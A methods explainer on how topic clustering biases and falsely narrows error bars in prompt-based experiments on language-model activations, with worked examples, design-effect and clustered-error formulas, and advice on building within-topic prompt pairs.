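# Controlling for topic clustering in prompt-based experiments on language-model internals

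## What these experiments measure and where topic enters

Topic clustering is the tendency of a language model's internal states to be more alike when prompts share a topic. Two questions about tax law, for example, produce more similar internal states than a question about tax law and one about football. This matters in experiments that give a model two kinds of prompts, such as honest and deceptive ones, and compare the resulting internal states. If the honest and deceptive prompts cover different topics, part of the measured difference comes from topic rather than honesty. Even when topics are balanced across the two kinds, ten prompts about tax law provide less independent information than ten prompts about different topics. Controlling for topic means writing the prompts and analysing the results so that neither problem distorts the conclusion.

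In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to the habit of treating a sample of language material as if it were all the material that exists. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) finds the same habit in current work on model internals, where researchers typically use one prompt wording and report the result as a fact about the model.

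### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which work in layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table, and each layer adds something to that vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the update as a sum:

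vector after layer *l* = vector after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward output comes from a further calculation at the token's own position. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models by editing this stream, describes it as the working representation from which the model produces its next token.

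An activation is this vector at one layer and one token position. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 20 tokens yields 640 activations, and the researcher has to choose which to use. Many studies use the last token of the prompt, because attention at that position can draw on the whole prompt.

### One experiment from start to finish

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of a statement. Their condition, the property an experimenter varies between prompts, was whether the statement was true. One dataset used the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", filled in sometimes with the right country and sometimes with a wrong one. Others covered the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Each dataset had one template and one topic, or subject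 matter.

Next, to choose an activation, they ran the model on two prompts that differed in one city, so that the final statement was true in one and false in the other. They copied activations from the first run into the second, one position and layer at a time. Activations at the end of the sentence strongly influenced whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". For the 13-billion-parameter model, they chose layer 15, at the punctuation mark that closes the statement. The punctuation mark was a useful choice because the main variation at the last word sometimes came from the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

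Then came the comparison. Marks and Tegmark averaged the activations of the true statements, averaged those of the false ones, and subtracted:

direction = mean activation (true) − mean activation (false)

This is the difference-in-means direction. To score a new statement, one multiplies its activation by the direction, number by number, and adds up the results. This dot product, called the projection, gives each prompt a single score, and a higher score places the statement further towards the "true" end. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the same method for misinformation. It computes a direction from claims set in contrasting prompts, scales it to length one, and projects the activations of bare claims onto it.

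The other common measurement is the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a property of the prompt from activations. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception, the model reads the same factual statement after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and a logistic regression learns to predict from the activations which instruction came first. Accuracy is the share of cases the probe gets right. Many papers instead report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random prompt from one condition above a random prompt from the other; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

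A linear probe and a projection both reduce the activation to a weighted sum, but the weights can be computed in different ways. Subtracting means gives the direction from one group's centre to the other's, while logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the training examples. Marks and Tegmark show that the logistic regression direction can tilt away from the difference in means when another feature overlaps with the one under study, so the two can differ even on identical data.

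Neither calculation refers to truth or honesty. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), which applies both to the same activations, notes that the difference in means captures whatever linear signal best separates the two conditions. This is fine as long as the condition is the only thing that differs. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can perform when trained without examples of its concept. They trained a probe on an image-recognition network to detect a concept such as horses, collected horseless pictures that it wrongly labelled as horses, and trained a second probe on those pictures in place of real horses. Over 148 concepts, the second kind of probe reached 74% accuracy on the real task, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The result comes from images, but the same reasoning applies to text. A good score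 shows that something in the activations correlates with the label, but it doesn't identify what that something is.

### Why topic is such a strong signal

A model trained to predict the next word has good reason to represent what a text is about. After a paragraph on storms, "hurricane" becomes likely and "parliament" does not. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, put this in the language of probability. If word order is ignored, which is roughly tolerable for topic though not for grammar, the best prediction of the next word averages over all the topics the text might have:

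P(next word | text so far) = sum over topics of P(next word | topic) × P(topic | text so far)

The last factor is an estimate of the topic. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) analyses this estimate in an artificial setting where each document draws its words from one of a fixed number of topics. The best predictor must infer the hidden topic from the context, and the length of context it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of topics, so going from a hundred topics to ten thousand doubles it. Real prompts are messier, but the result makes it plausible that the last token of an ordinary prompt already carries a fairly settled estimate of the topic.

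Measurements on real models agree with the argument. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to recover a document's main topic, out of twenty, as assigned by a standard statistical topic model. Probes on the best language model reached 88.5% accuracy on Wikipedia articles and 62.9% on newsgroup posts, compared with 58.1% and 27.3% on an untrained network of the same general design. Much of the signal therefore comes from the words themselves, which even random weights pass along, and training adds about 30 points on Wikipedia and 36 on newsgroups. The probes were also more accurate at positions where the model predicted the next word better. The models tested were GPT-2 and Llama 2, which are now old. *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (2023) reports a similar effect in an LSTM, the type of network that preceded transformers, whose hidden state accounts for 62% of the variance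 in the topic proportions of held-out news articles.

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, fed scientific abstracts from six fields to 11 models and tested whether a flat boundary could completely separate the models' representations of each pair of fields. It could for most of the 15 pairs, increasingly so in the later layers. The usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering. The researchers excluded fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts because any two groups become separable when there are fewer examples than dimensions, which makes the test uninformative. Most experiments on model internals use far fewer prompts than that. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts.

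Cruder summaries of the activations also differ by topic. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) reduced the activations at each layer to a single number, their spread. Questions on mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities still followed recognisably different curves across the layers of several generative models. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) plots activations for 14 school subjects and finds separate clusters at layers 2, 8 and 19. These plots deserve less weight than the other results because reducing thousands of dimensions to a plot can distort distances, which is why Saglam and colleagues avoided such plots.

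### A model for one score

Whether it is a projection or the weighted sum inside a probe, the score of a prompt has several ingredients, and an equation keeps them apart:

score = μ + αₜ + x(δ + γₜ) + noise

A commuter times the drive to work on dry and rainy days, over two routes. In this analogy, the routes are the topics and the weather is the condition.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the commuter's log |
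|---|---|---|
| μ (mu) | average score in the first condition, over all topics | a dry drive takes 30 minutes on average |
| αₜ (alpha) | topic baseline: what all prompts on topic t share, whatever their condition | the coast road takes 10 minutes more than average in any weather, the town road 10 less |
| x | 0 in the first condition, 1 in the second | 0 for dry, 1 for rain |
| δ (delta) | average effect of the condition | rain adds 5 minutes |
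| γₜ (gamma) | how far the effect on topic t departs from that average | the coast road floods, so rain costs 3 minutes more there, and 3 less in town |
| noise | everything particular to one prompt | a parked lorry, a run of red lights |

Ignoring noise, a rainy drive along the coast takes 30 + 10 + (5 + 3) = 48 minutes and a dry one takes 40. In town, a rainy drive takes 22 minutes and a dry one takes 20.

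If the topics are medicine and baking and the condition is urgent versus routine, the topic baseline αₜ for medicine is how far medical messages score above or below the average, whether they are urgent or routine. The average effect δ is how much urgency adds to the score on average across topics. The term γₜ lets that amount differ by topic, so urgency can add more for medicine than for baking.

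The equation holds if an activation is the sum of a part common to all prompts, a part for the topic, a part for the condition (with its variation by topic) and a remainder. Projecting that sum onto a direction with a dot product gives the same number as projecting each part separately and adding the results. The term αₜ is the projection of the topic's part, so it depends on both the topic and the direction. Medicine, for example, may have a large baseline along one direction and none along another. Treating activations as sums of these parts is a simplifying assumption, but it is enough to locate three errors.

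Bias arises when the two conditions cover different topics, because the measured difference between them then includes the difference between topic baselines. A commuter who logged only rainy drives on the coast and dry ones in town would estimate that rain adds 28 minutes instead of 5. False precision arises because prompts on one topic share αₜ and γₜ, so a formula that treats them as independent gives error bars that are too small. Leakage occurs when a probe is trained and tested on the same topics, and can score well by using what it learned about those topics instead of the condition.

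### Topic, wording, length and format

Prompts on the same topic can differ in wording, length and format, such as a multiple-choice question or an open-ended request. For example, a message about moving a dental appointment can be one curt line or a polite page.

Topics differ in more than their obvious vocabulary. When Saglam and colleagues masked the rarer words in scientific abstracts, most pairs of fields stayed separable until 50 to 60% of the words had been masked. Wording also has an effect when the topic is constant. The same group gave models identical questions with and without a 15-token instruction to reason step by step, and the two versions were separable more consistently than the scientific fields.

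Noël studied difference-in-means directions meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. He wrapped the same task text in 36 combinations of test-like and everyday framing and compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different framings had a cosine of only 0.37, although each pair of framings was supposed to express the same contrast.

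The benchmark usually used to score such directions is also confounded, because its test items are multiple-choice questions and its everyday items are real user requests. A classifier given only which words occurred in each item told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.993, and one given only length reached 0.595. On a second benchmark, of harmful and harmless instructions, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.799.

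The position of a difference between prompts can also affect the result. *Contrastive Projection* (2026), which subtracts the activations of matched prompts to cancel whatever they share, found that changing the capitalisation of the first token produced a large difference with no readable meaning. The paper attributes this to the position of the change and predicts that any other difference in the first token would have the same effect.

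In the score equation, αₜ includes the effect of any feature that all prompts on a topic share. If the conditions always differ in wording, length or format, the effect of that difference is included in δ and cannot be distinguished from the effect under study. Balancing the topics does not remove it.

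## How shared topics bias a comparison and shrink its error bars

The score equation gives the exact size of the false difference that appears when two conditions cover different topics. Call the conditions A and B, with x = 1 in A and x = 0 in B. Suppose for now that the condition has the same effect on every topic, so γₜ is zero. Over many prompts the noise averages out, which leaves:

mean score in A = μ + δ + sum over topics of (share of A's prompts on topic t × αₜ)

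mean score in B = μ + sum over topics of (share of B's prompts on topic t × αₜ)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes μ:

difference in means = δ + sum over topics of (share in A − share in B) × αₜ

The sum after δ is the bias. A topic contributes to it only if its share differs between the two conditions, and it contributes more if its baseline is far from the rest. The commuter's one-sided log made the effect of rain look 23 minutes larger than it was. The baselines account for 20 of those minutes, and the flooding on the coast road accounts for the other 3.

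### An example with no true effect

Suppose condition A is urgent prompts, condition B is routine ones, and urgency has no effect on the score at all. The urgent prompts are 70% medical and 30% about cooking, and the routine prompts are 30% medical and 70% about cooking. Medical prompts have a baseline of 2.0 and cooking prompts a baseline of 0. Then:

- mean score in A = 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4
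- mean score in B = 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.6
- difference in means = 0.8

Only the gap between the baselines matters. Baselines of +1.0 and −1.0 also give 0.8, because the shares in each condition add up to one, so any constant added to every baseline cancels.

Adding more prompts does not remove this bias. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then 100 prompts per condition give an estimate of about 0.8 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.18. With 10,000 prompts per condition, the interval narrows to 0.76 to 0.84, which makes the researcher more confident in an effect that doesn't exist. The same imbalance can also hide a real effect. If urgency lowered the score by 0.8, the measured difference would be zero.

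The algebra applies to whole activations as well as to single scores. If urgency has no effect on the activations, the difference-in-means direction from these prompts equals 0.4 times (the average medical activation minus the average cooking activation). The researcher would label this topic direction "urgency", and it would give a high urgency score to any new medical prompt, however routine. A probe could also learn topic instead of urgency. If it labels every medical prompt urgent and every cooking prompt not urgent, it is right 70% of the time on these prompts.

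When every topic has the same share in both conditions, each bracket in the sum is zero and the bias disappears. This holds whatever the baselines are, so nobody has to measure them. That is the main argument for writing prompts in within-topic pairs.

### Evidence that topic stands in for the target

In *Topic Aware Probing*, an early attempt to measure how much probes depend on topic, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) studied BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019. They sorted sentences into topics with a statistical topic model and trained a probe on sentences from one topic. They then tested it on unused sentences from that topic and on sentences from the other topics. A large gap between the two scores means that part of what the probe learned holds only for the topic it was trained on.

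The method was first checked on detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had swapped places. Topic should not help with this task, because swapping words leaves the vocabulary unchanged. The AUROC was higher on familiar topics than on new ones by at most 0.026, and usually by about 0.01. The main task was to tell idiomatic uses of a phrase from literal ones, such as blowing the whistle on a scandal from blowing a trumpet. Here the gap ranged from 0.088 to 0.133 across the layers of the two models. At BERT's best layer, the AUROC was 0.861 on the training topic and 0.771 on the others, so on new topics the probe lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

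Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher ran the same test on GloVe, an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. Averaging those vectors over a sentence discards word order, so the average reflects little besides topic. These averages still scored 0.775 on familiar topics and 0.657 on new ones. Word choice alone can therefore account for much of the apparent skill at recognising idioms.

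The gap in the idiom result combines the effects of new topics and new expressions, because the dataset's 2,566 sentences were built around only 53 expressions, and sentences with the same expression often fell into the same topic. The scores also varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of around 0.11 on familiar topics. Still, BERT scored 0.771 on new topics, well above guessing, so topic inflated the score but doesn't account for all of it.

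In a more recent case from language teaching, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) asked whether language models represent a writer's proficiency in a foreign language (*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*). They trained probes on the activations of seven models to predict the ratings of 6,049 essays by learners of seven languages. The essays came from nine collections, and each was rated on the standard European scale from beginner to advanced.

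Topic is correlated with proficiency in such material because learners usually write to answer an exam question, and exam questions differ by level. The collections also differ in level. The Italian collection has only two upper-intermediate essays out of 806, while one of the English collections has 218 out of 488, plus 155 at the advanced levels. A probe that detects the exam question, or just the collection, can therefore predict the rating fairly well without any representation of proficiency.

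The researchers scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large misses more than small ones, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When the training and test essays came from the same mixture of collections, the average over all probes was 0.587. When the test essays came from a collection absent from training, it fell to 0.379, a drop of 35%, although the paper gives it as 37.9%. A simple baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446 on the same mixture and 0.336 on new collections. The probes' lead over this baseline therefore shrank by about 70%, from 0.141 to 0.043.

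This drop cannot be attributed to topic alone, because a new collection usually also brings a new language, kind of task and rating method, and the experiment does not separate them. Even the baseline, which had no access to the words themselves, lost a quarter of its score. The experiment does show that a probe can look successful on a mixed test set while depending heavily on features of the collections. Isolating the effect of topic would require a test on held-out topics that keeps the language, task and rating method the same.

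### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Suppose now that a researcher randomly draws ten topics for the urgent prompts and ten others for the routine ones. The bias term would average out to zero over many such studies, but in any single study one set of topics will happen to have higher baselines than the other. The bias is therefore a source of random error, and the error bar has to include it.

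The usual formula for the standard error of a mean, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts, assumes that the prompts are independent. Prompts that share a baseline are not independent. If the first of twenty such prompts scores unusually high, the other nineteen probably do too.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how strong this sharing is. Among prompts in one condition:

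ρ = variance between topics / (variance between topics + variance within topics)

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between the scores of two prompts on the same topic. A value of 0 means that knowing the topic doesn't help predict the score, and a value of 1 means that all prompts on a topic score the same.

To see what this does to a mean, take k topics with m prompts each. The variation between topics averages out only over the k topics, while the variation within topics averages out over all k × m prompts:

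variance of the mean = (variance between topics) / k + (variance within topics) / (k × m)

Writing both parts in terms of ρ and the total variance gives:

variance of the mean = (total variance / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the textbook result for independent prompts. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It comes from survey sampling, where interviewing several people in one village raises the same problem. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would yield the same precision.

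With 10 topics of 20 prompts each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 200 prompts therefore give about as much information as 200 / 6.7 ≈ 30 independent prompts, and the standard error is √6.7 ≈ 2.6 times what the usual formula gives. The table shows other ways to divide 200 prompts among topics at the same ρ.

| Topics | Prompts per topic | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | True standard error relative to the usual formula |
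|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 4 | 1.9 | 105 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 54 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 30 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 50 | 15.7 | 13 | 4.0 |

Writing more prompts on the same topics soon adds little information. With a within-topic correlation of ρ = 0.3, ten topics can never provide more information than about 33 independent prompts (10 / 0.3), however many prompts each topic has. Twenty prompts per topic already provide as much as about 30 independent prompts.

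ρ depends on the direction because topic baselines do, and it would be high for the false urgency direction above. Researchers therefore need to estimate ρ from their own scores instead of using a value from another study.

### Clark's argument

The same problem arises in experiments on reading and memory, where Clark named it as a fallacy in 1973. In a typical experiment, participants decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word, and the researcher compares their response times for, say, nouns and verbs. Each word belongs to only one condition. If the nouns on the list happen to be easy, nouns in general will seem faster to recognize, and testing more participants on the same list will not reveal the mistake.

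Psychologists at the time allowed for differences between participants but not for differences between words. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) summarise Clark's reply that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and that the analysis has to allow for both. Clark proposed a test statistic that does this, quasi-F, and a simpler approximation, min-F′.

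Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulated experiments to compare statistical tests. Tests that allowed for variation among participants alone, or among words alone, could in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which means at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%. They also found that Clark's statistics were too conservative when the words varied little or when participants differed little in their response to the treatment.

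The second finding weakened Clark's influence on practice. For a time, the *Journal of Memory and Language* made reporting min-F′ standard, but it never required the result to be significant. According to Barr and colleagues, researchers settled on the looser convention of running one test over participants and another over words, and accepting an effect if both were significant. This convention produces more false positives the more the effect varies across people and words.

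Raaijmakers and colleagues raised an objection in 1999 that matters more for experiments on model internals (described in a seminar presentation by Schuurman, 2011). Clark's argument assumes that researchers draw the words in each condition at random and independently. In practice, they often match the two lists for difficulty or rotate the same words through both conditions. This removes much of the difference between the lists, and therefore much of the false precision. So whether ignoring the words makes the error bars too small depends on how the researcher assigned words to conditions.

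### When ignoring topics makes the error bars too large

Barr and colleagues give the example of a pet-food company that tests two recipes on seven cats over 28 days and records 56 meals. Each cat eats both recipes. They call the clustering "a double-edged sword". Having only seven cats, rather than 56, should lower confidence that the result holds for cats in general. But because each cat ate both recipes, the analyst can subtract out differences in how much the cats eat regardless of recipe.

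In the score equation, αₜ is a cat's general appetite and γₜ is its particular liking for one recipe. When every topic appears equally in both conditions, αₜ cancels from the difference between the two means. The usual formula for comparing two independent groups still counts the spread in αₜ as noise, even though it no longer affects the result.

The table compares three experiments, each with 200 prompts per condition, 20 on each topic. The scores in condition B have a total variance of 1, and ρ is 0.3.

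| Design | True standard error of the difference | Standard error when ignoring topics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 topics in A, 10 different topics in B | 0.26 | 0.10 | 2.6 times too small |
| The same 10 topics in A and B, with an equal effect on each | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.2 times too large |
| The same 10 topics in A and B, with an effect that varies by topic (standard deviation 0.5) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 1.7 times too small |

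In the first design, a test that ignores topics would have a false positive rate of about 45% instead of the intended 5%. In the second, the same test overstates the standard error and would miss some real effects. The overstatement grows with ρ, and at ρ = 0.74 the standard error would be about twice as large as it should be. Analyzing paired differences recovers the lost precision.

The third row shows that the second row's result is fragile. The topics' baselines still cancel, but the variation in the effect between topics does not, and it averages out over only ten topics. With these numbers, a standard deviation of 0.18 in the effect is enough to make the usual standard error too small again, rather than too large. Balancing the topics therefore certainly removes the bias, but it doesn't make the usual standard error reliable.

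### Miller's clustered standard error

Clark's concern reached the evaluation of language models in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Many benchmarks draw their questions in groups. DROP and RACE-H, for example, ask several questions about one passage, and MGSM gives each mathematics question in several languages. Miller recommends a standard error that social scientists already used for such data:

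(clustered error)² = (usual error)² + (1/n²) × sum of (score i − mean) × (score j − mean)

The sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j from the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If two questions about one passage both score above the overall mean, or both below it, the product of their deviations from the mean is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a passage are unrelated, positive and negative products roughly cancel and the usual standard error remains. If all scores within a passage are identical, each passage counts as one observation. The same formula applies to experiments on activations, with topics in place of passages and projections in place of scores.

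The formula has a practical advantage over the design effect, since it needs neither a separate estimate of ρ nor clusters of equal size. Miller applied it to real results from Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | What the questions in a cluster share | Usual error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | one question in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
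| RACE-H | a passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

MGSM has 250 questions in ten versions each. Squaring the ratio of 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5. With ten versions per question, the design effect equals 1 + 9ρ, so ρ is about 0.28, close to the value in the worked example. Miller concludes that the published confidence intervals for Meta's Llama 3 models on reading comprehension are probably too narrow, because they don't account for the clustering.

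*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper introducing a software library for comparing models, wrongly attributes the threefold ratio to repeated sampling of the same question. The ratio comes from DROP, where each cluster consists of different questions about one passage. The library handles both kinds of cluster with a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole clusters at random from the data and records how much the result changes.

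In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, for example, Kaplan (2026) tests whether further training changes a model's tendencies, such as its acceptance of human oversight. Kaplan wrote 30 questions per tendency and six paraphrases of each, which makes 180 prompts per tendency. The analysis resamples whole questions, so the sample size is effectively 30.

### How large the error is in practice

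*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect against real benchmark results. The first benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, contains many variants of each school mathematics problem, made by changing the names and numbers in a template. Qiu had a small mathematics model solve the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 and measured how much the score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each set had one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten problems from each of ten templates.

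The usual confidence intervals did not widen to match but stayed about 13.5 points wide. The share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%, when it should have been 95%. The intraclass correlation for templates was about 0.74, so ten variants of one problem gave Qiu little more information than a single variant.

The second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. The correlation between tasks from the same project was much lower, with a median of 0.034 across 129 AI systems. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Much of the correlation arose because some projects had harder tasks than others.

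These measurements are of right and wrong answers, so they don't directly estimate ρ for a projection, but they suggest how it may depend on the way prompts are written. If a researcher makes twenty prompts by changing the names in one template, the prompts resemble the GSM-Symbolic variants, and ρ is probably high. Prompts that share only a subject, and differ in wording and task, are more like the programming tasks from one project.

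Qiu also found limits to both remedies. The simple design effect predicted that the standard deviation on GSM-Symbolic would grow 2.8 times, but it grew 3.5 times. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The sets of 100 used up a large part of the available pool, which made their scores unusually stable. An estimate that accounted for this matched the observed increase almost exactly.

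The cluster bootstrap was unreliable when there were few clusters. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. With one project they never did, because a single cluster contains no information about how clusters differ. This matters for work on activations, which often uses about ten topics. To fix the problem, Qiu estimated ρ from separate data and widened the usual interval accordingly. The widened intervals contained the model's true average success rate on single attempts between 93% and 98% of the time.

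A third experiment in the same paper connects false precision to bias. It used MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems divided into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each draw used only 12 of the groups, the usual interval contained the true score 58% of the time, and the design effect roughly predicted the extra variation. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels the same in every draw, the interval contained the true score 99% of the time. A high ρ therefore has two possible remedies. If the topics in a study are a sample from many, the error bars must be wider. If the researcher can fix the mix of topics in advance and wants a conclusion only about that mix, fixing it removes most of the extra variation.

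*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the largest recent estimates of how much reported standard errors understate uncertainty. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected errors were about two to three times as large. Kaplan quotes the result as 40 to 60% and applies it to typical evaluations, but the paper reports the higher range, and only for those two applications.

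In Messing's work, most of the error missing from the error bars comes from sources other than topic. Many evaluations use a second language model, called a judge, to score the answers. A lenient judge raises every score it gives, just as a topic baseline raises every score on a topic, and adding more questions does not average this out. In the safety application, the choice of judge and its interactions with questions and prompt wording accounted for 73% of the variance of the result. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between question categories accounted for 7.7%, compared with 72.2% for differences between questions within a category.

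Messing computed the usual 95% intervals for comparisons between pairs of chatbots, using one judge and one prompt wording. With 100 comparisons, the intervals performed reasonably well. With 2,000, only 78% of them contained the true value, because they had narrowed around that judge's opinion. Adding more prompts on the same few topics likewise narrows the interval for a projection around the value for those topics.

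One of Messing's examples is a case of the mistake Clark described. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents working at a computer's command line, bases its error bars on repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. These error bars don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences in the software that runs the agents, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

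## Building prompt pairs within a topic

Within-topic pairs, with one prompt per condition, give every topic the same share of both conditions, so the topic baselines cancel. For a study of urgent and routine messages, two such pairs might look like this:

| Topic | Pair | Condition | Prompt | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentistry | D1 | urgent | My crown fell out and I'm in pain. Can the dentist see me right away? | 15 |
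| Dentistry | D1 | routine | My crown feels fine and needs a check. Can the dentist see me in May? | 15 |
| Baking | B1 | urgent | My bread is burning and the oven door is stuck. How do I open it? | 15 |
| Baking | B1 | routine | My bread is cooling and the oven door is greasy. How do I clean it? | 15 |

### From a list of topics to a finished set

The researcher first makes a list of topics, because the result will apply at most to the kinds of topic on that list. They can write the list by hand or use software to group a large collection of real prompts by subject. Either way, drawing topics at random from a long list is safer than using the first ones that come to mind, such as fires and hospitals for urgent messages. Fifty topics with two pairs each usually give more information than five topics with twenty pairs each.

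Some topics can't be written naturally in both conditions. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) turned everyday chat requests into exam questions. A language model first sorted the requests by the kind of benchmark they could fit (general knowledge, school science or arithmetic), and Devbunova rewrote only those that fitted one. This filter avoids absurd prompts but limits the conclusion to requests that could pass as exam questions. Researchers who exclude topics this way should do so before looking at any activations, and should report the rule they used.

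The next decision is whether to compare the condition with its opposite or with a neutral prompt. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "This film is wonderful", which could be paired with "This film is awful" or with "This film lasts two hours". The two pairings give different directions. One of the paper's prompt sets has 24 topics for each of three concepts. Each sentiment or political topic appears in two opposing and two neutral versions, so both comparisons are possible on the same topics.

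Pairs meant to contrast a concept with its absence can easily end up contrasting it with its opposite. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used about 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts, including deception and urgency. Fourteen language models wrote the sentences, and a pair stayed in the set only if several models agreed on its label. One sentence in each pair was supposed to express the concept and the other to leave it out. When 31 people rated a sample of 180 pairs, only 119 (66%) passed cleanly. For moral valence, none of the ten sampled pairs did, because the supposedly neutral sentences described bad behaviour. The resulting direction runs from bad to good instead of from morally neutral to morally loaded. Henry points out that a high probe score cannot rule out this mistake, because a probe also separates opposites well.

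Within a pair, the two prompts should match in length, register (how formal or colloquial they are) and format. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, a 2026 study of steering, instructs the model that writes its examples to keep the same sentence structure, length and context, and to change only the words that carry the concept. Models do not always follow such instructions, so the researcher should measure the lengths afterwards. Researchers can match prompts from existing collections by selection. In Devbunova's data, the exam questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat requests 113. Devbunova sorted the exam questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of chat requests from each bin.

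Features that stay constant within a pair should vary across pairs. If every pair has the form "The [profession] finished [his/her] work", the resulting gender direction may work only for sentences of that form. To avoid this, *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which has an AI agent build its own directions, instructs the agent to write 25 pairs that vary in sentence structure, profession and subject area. The two prompts in each pair must differ only in the word that carries the concept.

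Next, a person or a second model reads each prompt on its own, without knowing the intended condition, and assigns a label. In Henry's original data, about 72% of the pairs for exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system) had their labels reversed. This makes the difference in means 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times the true difference, so the direction is less than half as long as it should be and points the wrong way. Henry found and corrected the error, but his measure of how directions rotate between layers ignores sign and would not have shown a reversal.

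Finally, each prompt needs a record of its topic, pair, condition and author (a person or a model). Pair identifiers make it possible to subtract one member of a pair from the other, and topic identifiers make it possible to hold out whole topics for testing. During cleaning, the pair identifiers also show which partner to remove when a prompt fails the blind check, since removing only one of the two would leave the topics unbalanced.

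### Minimal pairs, rewrites and full crossings

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in as few words as possible. The method comes from tests of grammar, which usually check whether a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen introduced it in 2018 to evaluate language models systematically, and a later benchmark, BLiMP, contains 67,000 such pairs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies the method to activations. It pairs true statements with false ones such as "The Sun is a planet", and subtracts one activation from the other to cancel the shared topic and wording. Its basic set has 45 pairs on common facts such as capitals and chemical symbols.

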